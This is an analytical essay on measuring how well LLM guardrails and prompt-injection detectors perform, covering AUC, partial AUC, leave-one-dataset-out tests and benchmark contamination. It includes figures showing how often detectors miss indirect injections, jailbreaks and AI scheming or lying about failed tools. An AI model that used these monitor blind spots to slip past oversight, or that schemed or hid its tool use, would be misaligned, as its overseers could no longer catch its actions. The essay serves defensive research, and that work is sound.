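| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Among the existing detectors, Prompt Guard 1 clearly has the highest AUC, but at an FPR of 1% it catches only 12.8% of attacks, while InjecGuard catches 20.4%. Similarly, when the security company ProtectAI updated its detector, the AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.705 but the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 7% to 2%. Flagging inputs at random at that FPR would catch 1% of attacks.

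AUC is still somewhat informative here. The Llama 8B version is best on every measure, and AUC and TPR at 1% FPR rank seven of the ten pairs of existing detectors in the same order. The rankings differ more among the good detectors. FLAN-T5-large has more than three times as many parameters as FLAN-T5-base and a higher AUC, but its TPR at 1% FPR is 15 percentage points lower. Some of this may be luck, since Jacob and colleagues found that results at very low FPRs varied with how they split off their validation data.

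Even detectors with equal AUCs can differ greatly at a low FPR. Jacob and colleagues trained another version of the Llama 8B detector without chat data and compared the two on application inputs. Both had an AUC of 0.998, but at an FPR of 0.05% the original caught 53.7% of attacks and the version without chat data caught 70.9%.

Jacob and colleagues set each detector's thresholds using the evaluation data, and they later wrote that they should have used the validation data. This matters little for comparing detectors, since all of them got the same advantage. But an operator who must set the threshold in advance can't count on hitting the target FPR so closely.

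### Why curves cross

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) explain in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* that if one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, its classifier is better at every threshold and has the larger area under the curve (AUC). But if the curves cross, AUC only shows which curve is higher on average, and the one with the smaller AUC may be higher at the false alarm rates the operator needs.

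The curves for Prompt Guard 1 and InjecGuard cross at least three times. InjecGuard is ahead at an FPR of 0.05%, Prompt Guard at 0.1%, and InjecGuard again at 0.5% and 1%. Prompt Guard must overtake it again above 1%, because its area under the curve is larger. The crossings at the lowest FPRs may be noise, since an FPR of 0.05% would amount to only 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 test inputs had been benign.

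Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that ROC curves are likely to cross in practice because developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps. They therefore mostly compare versions with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found only one dataset where a single classifier was best along the whole curve.

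A simple model shows how a crossing can arise. Suppose two guardrails give benign inputs scores that follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One guardrail, which I will call "wide", gives unsafe inputs scores with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. The other, "narrow", gives them scores with mean 1.98 and standard deviation 0.5. For bell curves, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

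where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unsafe scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This gives 0.961 for the wide guardrail and 0.962 for the narrow one. Both have the same benign scores, so a given threshold produces the same FPR for each.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR, wide | TPR, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 27.8% | 1.3% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 56.9% | 24.4% |
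| 1.64 | 5% | 80.4% | 74.9% |
| 1.46 | 7.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At an FPR of 1%, the wide guardrail catches more than twice as many attacks. Its average unsafe input scores 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2.33. The narrow guardrail's unsafe scores cluster around 1.98, so most of them fall just short. Once the threshold drops below 1.46, the clustering helps the narrow guardrail, because it gives few unsafe inputs very low scores. Its lead is only a few points, but it extends over more than 90% of the FPR axis, enough to make up for the large deficit at low FPRs.

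### Partial AUC

One remedy is to measure the area only where the operator would use the curve. The partial AUC up to an FPR of α is

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

where f is the FPR. Its maximum is α, so a partial AUC up to 1% is never more than 0.01. Dividing by α gives the average TPR over the range. This is also the chance that a random unsafe input outscores a random benign input from the highest-scoring share α. In effect, it is an ordinary AUC against only the benign inputs most likely to cause false alarms.

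The ten messages scored earlier are too few for an FPR of 1%, but they can illustrate how to calculate the partial AUC up to an FPR of one third. The two highest-scoring benign messages are the Python question and the question about cleaning products. Two of the four unsafe messages score higher than the Python question, and three score higher than the cleaning question. The average TPR over this range is (0.50 + 0.75)/2, or 0.625, and the partial AUC is a third of that, 0.208.

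The standardized form rescales the partial AUC so that chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1, as for an ordinary AUC. A classifier that guesses follows the diagonal, and the area under the diagonal up to α is α²/2, so

$$\text{pAUC}_{\text{std}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC}(\alpha) - \alpha^2/2}{\alpha - \alpha^2/2}\right)$$

For the ten messages this gives 0.775. For the two bell-curve guardrails, the measures compare as follows.

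| Measure | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.961 | 0.962 |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 0.0044 | 0.0012 |
| Average TPR below 1% FPR | 44% | 12% |
| Standardized partial AUC | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 57% | 24% |

The wide guardrail is well ahead on every measure except AUC. Anyone who publishes a partial AUC should state its range and whether it is standardized, because the same curve has a partial AUC of 0.0044 before standardization and 0.72 after.

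For most operators, TPR at a fixed FPR is easier to use than partial AUC. It describes one operating point in terms that need no explanation, such as "catches 57% of attacks while flagging 1% of benign messages". But it depends heavily on a few benign scores. With 1,000 benign test inputs, an FPR of 1% puts the threshold at about the tenth-highest benign score, and a gap or a tie there can shift the TPR a lot. Partial AUC averages over the top ten scores and is usually steadier, but it still depends on only ten benign inputs.

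Partial AUC has the same weakness as AUC, because curves can cross within the chosen range. FLAN-T5-base and FLAN-T5-large cross at an FPR of roughly 0.2%. Joining the published points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an average TPR below 1% FPR of about 55% for the base model and 46% for the large one. Below 0.1% FPR, the averages are about 19% and 28%. An operator aiming for an FPR of 0.1% should therefore prefer the large model, even though partial AUC up to 1% is higher for the base model. It is sensible to report the TPR at several FPRs, as Jacob and colleagues do, and to plot the curve with a logarithmic FPR axis so that the left end is visible. AUPRC also gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but it changes with the base rate.

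### Hand's objection to AUC

Crossing curves were already a familiar problem in 2009, when Hand raised the more basic objection that AUC in effect judges each classifier by a different standard.

The argument starts from costs. Let c be the cost of missing an unsafe input, as a share of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm. If the two are equally bad, c is 0.5. With a base rate of π, the average loss per input is

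$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

For each value of c, some threshold minimizes this loss. An operator who is unsure of c can find the minimum loss for each possible value and average these losses, giving more weight to the values of c that seem more likely.

Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind. If the weights on the best thresholds follow the distribution of the classifier's own scores, the average loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC), so a higher AUC means a lower loss. This assumes a smooth curve that bulges upward throughout; Hand treats other curves separately. Each threshold corresponds to a value of c, so weighting thresholds also weights costs, and two classifiers with different score distributions get different cost weights. But the harm of a missed attack relative to a false alarm doesn't depend on which guardrail the operator buys. Hand likens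 comparing classifiers by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

In one of his examples, two curves both have an AUC of 0.75. AUC implicitly puts a weight of about 0.7 on the two errors being equally costly for one curve, and no weight on that for the other. He proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same weights on costs for every classifier. By default, the weights are highest where the two errors cost the same and fall to zero at the extremes. In a small bank dataset, AUC and H rank two classifiers differently, though the differences are small. One classifier had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038).

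### The reply and what followed

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to do this, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another. Suppose instead that all cost ratios are equally likely, and that the threshold is the score of an input picked at random, whatever the costs. With the two classes weighted equally, the expected loss is then

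$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The weights on costs are now the same for every classifier, so the objection no longer applies. The constant ¼ is the loss from choosing thresholds badly, which even a perfect ranking incurs. Flach and colleagues also pointed out that Hand's objection doesn't affect the interpretation of AUC as the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative. They considered the H measure's default weights at least as arbitrary as equal weights.

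Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accepted that AUC can be coherent if the threshold is set to flag a certain share of inputs. A review team that can read only a fixed number of flagged messages a day works this way. Different guardrails would then need different thresholds to flag the same share. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, and they thought this would seldom suit a real application. They added that whether partial AUC is coherent depends on how the user chooses the range and the threshold within it.

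For guardrails, I think this last exchange matters more than whether AUC is coherent. A threshold set at the score of a random input flags about half of all traffic on average. No operator would run a guardrail that way, so even if Flach and colleagues are right that AUC is coherent, it measures performance under conditions that don't occur. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) more practically recommend comparing classifiers by their expected loss under the method that will set the threshold, given what the user knows about base rates and how bad each kind of error is. For an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms, that means comparing TPR at that FPR.

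In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) restate the objection for medicine in terms of base rates. They show that, for calibrated scores, AUC is equivalent to averaging accuracy over a range of base rates, but the model's own scores determine the weight on each. They suggest that ranking measures became popular in machine learning because researchers were mostly comparing new architectures and training methods, not preparing a system for use.

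### What AUC is still good for

AUC remains useful when nobody knows the threshold yet. Hand and colleagues make this point about threshold-free measures generally, but warn that the ranking these measures give may not hold once a particular threshold is in use. A developer releasing a guardrail to many operators has no single FPR to report, because some operators block messages automatically and others sort them for review. The developer can still easily publish a few TPRs next to the AUC.

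AUC is also useful when a test set is too small to measure TPR reliably at a low FPR. With 200 benign inputs, an FPR of 1% means two false alarms, so a TPR measured there would be close to meaningless. AUC uses every input, so it can still show whether a change to the training data improved the ranking overall, though not whether it improved TPR at FPRs below 1%.

A low AUC can rule out a guardrail. By the earlier limits, a guardrail with an AUC of 0.70 can catch at most 71% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, whatever the shape of its curve. An operator who needs to catch 90% at that FPR can reject it without further testing. A high AUC justifies further testing, but it guarantees a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1% only if it is at least 0.999.

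## Testing on data the developer did not collect

A guardrail can have an AUC above 0.99 on held-out rows of its developer's data and still rank examples from other people's data much less accurately. To check for this, the developer first sets aside whole sources instead of random rows, then removes text that appears on both sides of the split. The developer next runs a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The developer runs the external benchmark last, after the model and threshold are final. Outsiders can usually run only the external benchmark, because the other steps require the training data.

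### Whole sources instead of random rows

Many developers shuffle their data and hold out a tenth or a quarter of the rows for testing. These rows are new to the model, but the training set contains other rows with the same template or author. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) measures the effect with prompts built from shared templates. The detector's accuracy on a random tenth of the data was 100% in every run. With the same settings but three types of attack withheld from training, its accuracy was 75.5%.

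Rows can also share an underlying request, which is harder to see than a shared template. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, describes a released attack set whose prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in the characters added at the end. A random split would put that request in both the training and the test data. The study therefore built a replacement set with 850 different requests. Rows that share a dataset, a template, a request or the model that wrote them should stay on the same side of the split.

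### Overlaps and near-duplicates

Holding out a whole dataset does not keep its text out of training if other datasets contain copies, and public datasets often reuse each other's text. Exact copies are easy to find. A common measure for near-copies is Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a prompt-injection detector, groups prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, along with prompts derived from the same parent, and keeps each group on one side of the train-test split. It also runs the usual split by rows, and the difference between the two results estimates how much leaked text improved the row-split result.

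A similarity cutoff of 0.8 can miss near-duplicates among short prompts. A 22-word prompt has 20 three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters three of them. The two versions then share 17 of 23 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.74.

Fomin checked 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of inputs had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All the duplicates were benign prompts shared between benign datasets. They make even a leave-one-dataset-out test slightly too easy, because copies of some held-out prompts remain in the training data.

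### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, uses it to score the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. With 17 datasets, this means training 17 classifiers. Each takes minutes to train if it is a probe, but training 17 large fine-tuned models could take too much compute.

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The benign data include Enron emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, leaving 17 to hold out. The classifier was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary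 five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Model under the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

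The printed AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. The AUC on the official test splits of six datasets was 0.997, so testing on new rows from the same sources found no problem that cross-validation had missed. A larger model didn't help much. In a partial run, Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.910 with datasets left out.

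Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so they have no AUC of their own, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers. Judging by the dataset sizes, about 98% of the malicious-benign pairs behind the 0.912 AUC contain inputs from different datasets, scored by different classifiers. If one classifier's scores are higher overall, these pairs can be in the wrong order even when each classifier ranks its own inputs well. This may explain some of the gap between the AUCs, but accuracy within single datasets fell too. On the jayavibhav dataset, which is half malicious, the probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test split to 69.1% when training excluded the dataset. On the safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

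Among the six datasets with both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on safeguard. The 95% interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, does not reflect this variation. An operator's traffic is in effect one more dataset, so the range across datasets is a better guide to the operator's AUC than the pooled interval. Even that range may be too narrow. If the operator's data were a seventh random draw from the same population of datasets, its AUC would have a 2/7 (29%) chance of falling outside the range of the first six.

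A good result on one dataset does not necessarily carry over to another model. When InjecAgent, a set of attacks that hide instructions in tool outputs, was excluded from training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

The test can also be too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when one of the two datasets was left out of training at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. Leaving out whole categories in this way lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points.

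### A smaller drop at IBM

Some studies find a smaller gap than Fomin's. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained four classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others, after removing duplicates within and between datasets. They also ran detectors they had not trained.

| Detector | AUC, held-out rows of the 18 datasets | AUC, nine other datasets |
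|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained for the study | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| GPT2, trained for the study | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| BERT, trained for the study | 0.994 | 0.945 |
| Random forest, trained for the study | 0.990 | 0.951 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| LangKit | 0.863 | 0.954 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.569 | 0.772 |

The trained classifiers did 2 to 5 points worse on the nine other datasets. But the three ready-made detectors all did better on them, which suggests that those datasets were easier. The trained classifiers' losses therefore probably understate how much their performance drops on unfamiliar sources. The nine datasets provided only 376 malicious prompts.

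A classifier's false positive rate can rise sharply even when its AUC drops only slightly. DeBERTa had the smallest drop in AUC, but its published precision and recall imply that its false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

### Dataset shortcuts

A classifier can raise its cross-validation score by recognizing which dataset a text comes from. Every input in Mosscap, one of Fomin's password datasets, is an attack and includes the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier could therefore get all of these inputs right by flagging that system prompt, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin uses the term "dataset shortcut" for a feature whose usefulness depends on particular datasets.

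Fomin tested how recognizable the datasets are by training a second classifier to identify which dataset each input came from. With features from a sparse autoencoder, its accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many rarely active features that people can often interpret. On the raw activations, which the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%. Either figure shows that shortcuts are available, but not that the probe relies on them, because any good representation would separate inputs as different as emails and password games.

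For more direct evidence, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when training uses every dataset, and w_j^(−i) is its weight with dataset i left out. A value near 1 means the feature's weight depends little on any single dataset. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, which gave 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

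Deleting Llama's 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets with only one class make shortcuts especially easy to learn, but they don't fully explain the gap, because accuracy on five datasets with both classes was still 12.5 points lower when training excluded the dataset being tested.

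Fomin then tried seven standard fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | What it does | Change with datasets left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalizes representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by size | Weights inputs by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
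| Milder reweighting | Weights inputs by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Category reweighting | Balances the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances unsafe and benign inputs within datasets | 0.0 |
| Shortcut removal | Sets Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. The projection result is the most informative, because deleting 16 random directions reduced performance by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to help identify attacks too, so deleting them removes useful information. The effect also varied between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

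Fomin tuned the fixes only moderately and doesn't rule out that adversarial training could work with better settings. All seven fixes also reuse the same 18 datasets. I expect data from new sources to help more than another way of weighting the old ones, but these experiments don't test that.

### The external benchmark

A benchmark is no longer an external test once its results influence the guardrail. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore keeps three outside test sets out of feature design, training, model selection and threshold tuning. The first tests jailbreaks broadly, the second contains ordinary injections and benign prompts, and the third pairs injections with harmless prompts worded like attacks. A detector that does badly only on the third set is probably reacting to suspicious words.

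Meta's Prompt Guard detectors are a good case for comparing a developer's figures with outside ones. *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version, gives an AUC of 0.997 for jailbreaks and 1.000 for injections on held-out rows from the training datasets. The AUC was 0.975 on a jailbreak dataset that Meta had not used in training. Meta also tested the detector on indirect injections from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, and the result is the 71.4% in the table below. The table's last three rows are from Fomin's test of Prompt Guard 2 at its default threshold.

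| Detector | Test data | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta's test, indirect injections | 1.0% | 71.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta's later private benchmark, jailbreaks | 1% | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | PromptShield, injections | 1% | 12.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta's private benchmark, jailbreaks | 1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Public datasets, jailbreaks | 0.4% | 48.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Public datasets, indirect injections | 0.4% | 37.3% |
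| Prompt Guard 2 | Public datasets, plain harmful requests | 0.4% | 36.7% |

For Prompt Guard 1, Jacob and colleagues contrast their 12.8% with Meta's 71%, but the two tests define the task differently. Meta counted an attack as caught if the detector gave it either of two attack labels, while Jacob and colleagues counted only one of them. Meta's benign inputs were documents with no embedded instructions, whereas PromptShield's are mostly requests and instructions.

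The 12.8% is therefore not a failed replication of the 71.4%, but it does show how few attacks the detector catches among inputs like PromptShield's when only one label counts. Differences in definition may not be the whole explanation, because the detector also scored only 21.2% on jailbreaks in Meta's own later benchmark, even though Meta built it to catch them.

The definition changed again for Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card defines a prompt as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful. A plain request for bomb-making instructions is outside that scope, so the 36.7% on harmful requests is a poor measure of the detector's quality. Many indirect injections are also outside it. Jailbreaks are the fairest comparison, and the outside TPR on them is half of Meta's. The lower FPR explains part of the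 difference, and role-play jailbreaks that contain no instruction to ignore anything may explain another part.

Fomin also found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of the password attacks. The detector's input was the whole conversation, including the system prompt about "LIGHTHOUSE", so it may have flagged the system prompt rather than the attacks. We can't tell which without benign conversations that use the same system prompt.

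At an FPR of 0.4%, Fomin's probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. These published figures don't support the claim in Fomin's summary that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at a matched FPR. The comparison may have been unfair to the probe, because Fomin kept each test dataset out of the probe's training but could not do the same for Prompt Guard 2.

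### When the benchmark may be in the training data

Anyone can train on a public benchmark, either deliberately or by using a larger collection that includes it. Suppose a guardrail catches 60% of new attacks and 99% of attacks it has trained on. If 30% of a benchmark's attacks were in its training data, its measured TPR would be 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 72%. A tester who sees only that rate can't distinguish this guardrail from one that catches 72% of new attacks. Training on rewritten copies of the benchmark's prompts, or on prompts from the same templates, can similarly raise the measured TPR even if no prompts match exactly.

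To rule this out, a tester has to compare the benchmark with the training data row by row. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, measures the overlap this way instead of inferring it from scores. But an outsider can't make this comparison when the training data is private. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2's training data only as a mix of open datasets, synthetic injections and data from its own attacks on earlier versions. Jacob and colleagues describe their overlap check on rival detectors as only a best effort.

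Using a benchmark published after the guardrail makes it less likely that the test prompts were in the training data, but new benchmarks often reuse old prompts. The developer can check for overlap much more easily than outside testers can, and could publish the number of matches without releasing the data.

Outsiders can also write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but was only 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

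Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets have very different mixes. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, but only 10 of the new ones are. A guardrail that flags very little therefore gets a high accuracy on the public set from the benign prompts alone. Young's published percentages are detailed enough to work out the TPRs to within a few points:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | TPR, public | TPR, new |
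|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but LlamaGuard's 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of attacks and benign prompts, because it catches about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Young concludes that all the guardrails got substantially worse on new attacks and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalize. However, a guardrail that flipped a coin would have no gap in accuracy between the two sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B comes first by Young's standard, but it also flagged about a third of the benign prompts.

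Even Qwen3Guard's drop doesn't prove that its training data included the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to be hard to detect and acknowledges that a difference in style could explain the drop as well as memorization could.

### Controlling the training data instead

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid the problem by training their own guardrails. They argue that existing guardrails have been trained on so much safety data that an outsider would have to discover several new kinds of failure to test them, and that developers would then probably add those failures to the next generation's training data. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes a fixed training set of about 85,000 labelled conversations that leaves out seven known kinds of failure. When they used a language model to check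 samples of the training set for these failures, it usually flagged less than 1% of the conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes.

The test then sets the threshold so that the guardrail flags 1% of the 2,160 safe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. The threshold therefore depends on about 22 conversations. The table gives the results for a guardrail based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and combined with two detectors that flag unusual conversations.

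| Unsafe conversations | TPR, guardrail alone | TPR, with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

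Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guardrail alone and 45.7% for the combination. These averages include the first row, which isn't a new kind of failure. Over the seven new kinds, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The top score on the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, 46.7%, also includes that row and is 40.3% without it.

The near-zero results are partly due to the training labels, which cover harmful conversations and don't define insecure code as unsafe. The jailbreak result is harder to excuse, because the kind of harm is familiar and only the presentation is new. More varied training data helped with only some failures. For each test set, Feng and colleagues added the other six to the training data. This improved detection of hidden tool use and scheming much more than training on those six one at a time did, but it made little difference on most of the other test sets.

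The 1% FPR in these results applies only to benign conversations like those in training. To test on unfamiliar benign data, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guardrail alone flagged none of them, while the guardrail combined with both detectors flagged 97.8%. One of the detectors measures how far a conversation's activations are from those of safe training examples. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's data cut the FPR of the guardrail combined with it from 98.4% to 7.6%. This fix needs little data, but developers can use it only if they know which unfamiliar benign data to expect.

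## When the benchmark's labels and mix differ from the developer's

A guardrail's AUC or AUPRC can be much lower on an external benchmark than on the developer's data even if the guardrail applies its own rules equally well to both. The benchmark's makers may call different things unsafe, include fewer unsafe inputs, or choose benign inputs that look more like attacks. A tester can check for each of these before concluding that the guardrail generalizes badly.

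### Whose rules the labels follow

The labelling policy of a dataset is the set of written rules that decide what counts as unsafe in it. Llama Guard dates from 2023 and newer guardrails have overtaken it, but its results are still instructive because Inan and colleagues tested two developers' classifiers on both developers' data. These are the AUPRCs on prompts:

| Classifier | Meta's test set | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
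|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |

Each classifier beats the other on the data its own developer labelled. Some of this advantage may come from text that resembles the classifier's training data rather than from matching labelling rules, but the rules clearly matter. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in Meta's dataset, 69% fall under criminal planning, illegal weapons or controlled substances. The API's eleven categories covered only hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so a question about shoplifting or growing cannabis would probably get a low score.

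The any-category rule, which uses the API's highest category score, helps when the same harm has different names in the API and the benchmark. It can't help when no API category covers the harm, and it adds false positives when the API's categories are broader than the benchmark's. For example, Google's Perspective API has a profanity category, so harmless messages with swear words become false positives on a benchmark that permits swearing.

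A missing category can reduce the TPR to zero. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails on industry-specific rules in *GUARDSET-X*, another version of their POLY-GUARD benchmark. Microsoft's Azure service has categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It caught none of the unsafe finance examples, which involve things like insider trading and money laundering.

For results by category, Inan and colleagues gave the commercial services the easier 1-vs-benign test, which drops unsafe prompts from other categories. Meta's dataset has 166 unsafe prompts about illegal weapons, 7,228 benign prompts and 6,603 that are unsafe for other reasons. Many of the last group, such as threats and robbery plans, probably resemble weapons requests. Llama Guard had to rank the weapons requests above them, but the commercial services did not. Dropping the other unsafe prompts also raises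 the share of positives from 1.2% to 2.2%, which by itself increases AUPRC.

Even on this easier test, the API scored 0.035 on weapons and 0.085 on controlled substances, where guessing would score about 0.02 and 0.07. Scores this close to chance are more likely to come from a missing category than from a poor classifier.

### Scope and strictness

Policies can differ in scope (which harms they cover) or strictness (how serious a case must be to count). A difference in scope changes which inputs should rank high, so it can lower AUC and AUPRC a lot. A difference in strictness mostly moves the dividing line within the same ranking, so it affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, more than it affects AUC or AUPRC.

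*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a dataset and set of guardrails from Nvidia, provides a good test of this. Its annotators marked ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution". Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard twice, counting these conversations as unsafe in a defensive version and as safe in a permissive one.

| Version | AUPRC, Nvidia's set | F1, Nvidia's set | AUPRC, OpenAI's set | F1, OpenAI's set |
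|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.68 |
| Permissive | 0.941 | 0.76 | 0.847 | 0.77 |

The defensive version has a clearly higher F1 on one set and a clearly lower F1 on the other, but the two versions have practically the same AUPRC.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows the same pattern for Alibaba's guardrail. On Nvidia's Aegis data, the 8B model has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, its F1 is 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode.

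Qwen3Guard's published average over seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0%, but this uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Using strict mode on every benchmark gives an average of 86.2%, and using loose mode gives 86.3%. Both are below the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. Choosing a mode after reading a benchmark's policy is reasonable, but choosing it by the score gives Qwen3Guard an advantage over the single-mode guardrails in the comparison.

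### How much a policy mismatch can cost

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) checked public benchmarks against the policy of its own guardrail. Two language models judged each item, and the paper excluded items where both disagreed with the benchmark's label. This removed 16% of the requests, including 31% of those labelled unsafe (792 of 2,574) but only 3% of those labelled safe (99 of 3,008). By the judges' reading, then, the benchmarks were much stricter than the Iris policy.

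Imagine a guardrail that applies the Iris policy perfectly and is tested on the original labels. Let a be the share of the benchmark's unsafe inputs that the policy considers benign, and b the share of its benign inputs that the policy considers unsafe. If the disputed inputs score like others that the policy treats the same way, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-a)(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = 1 - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

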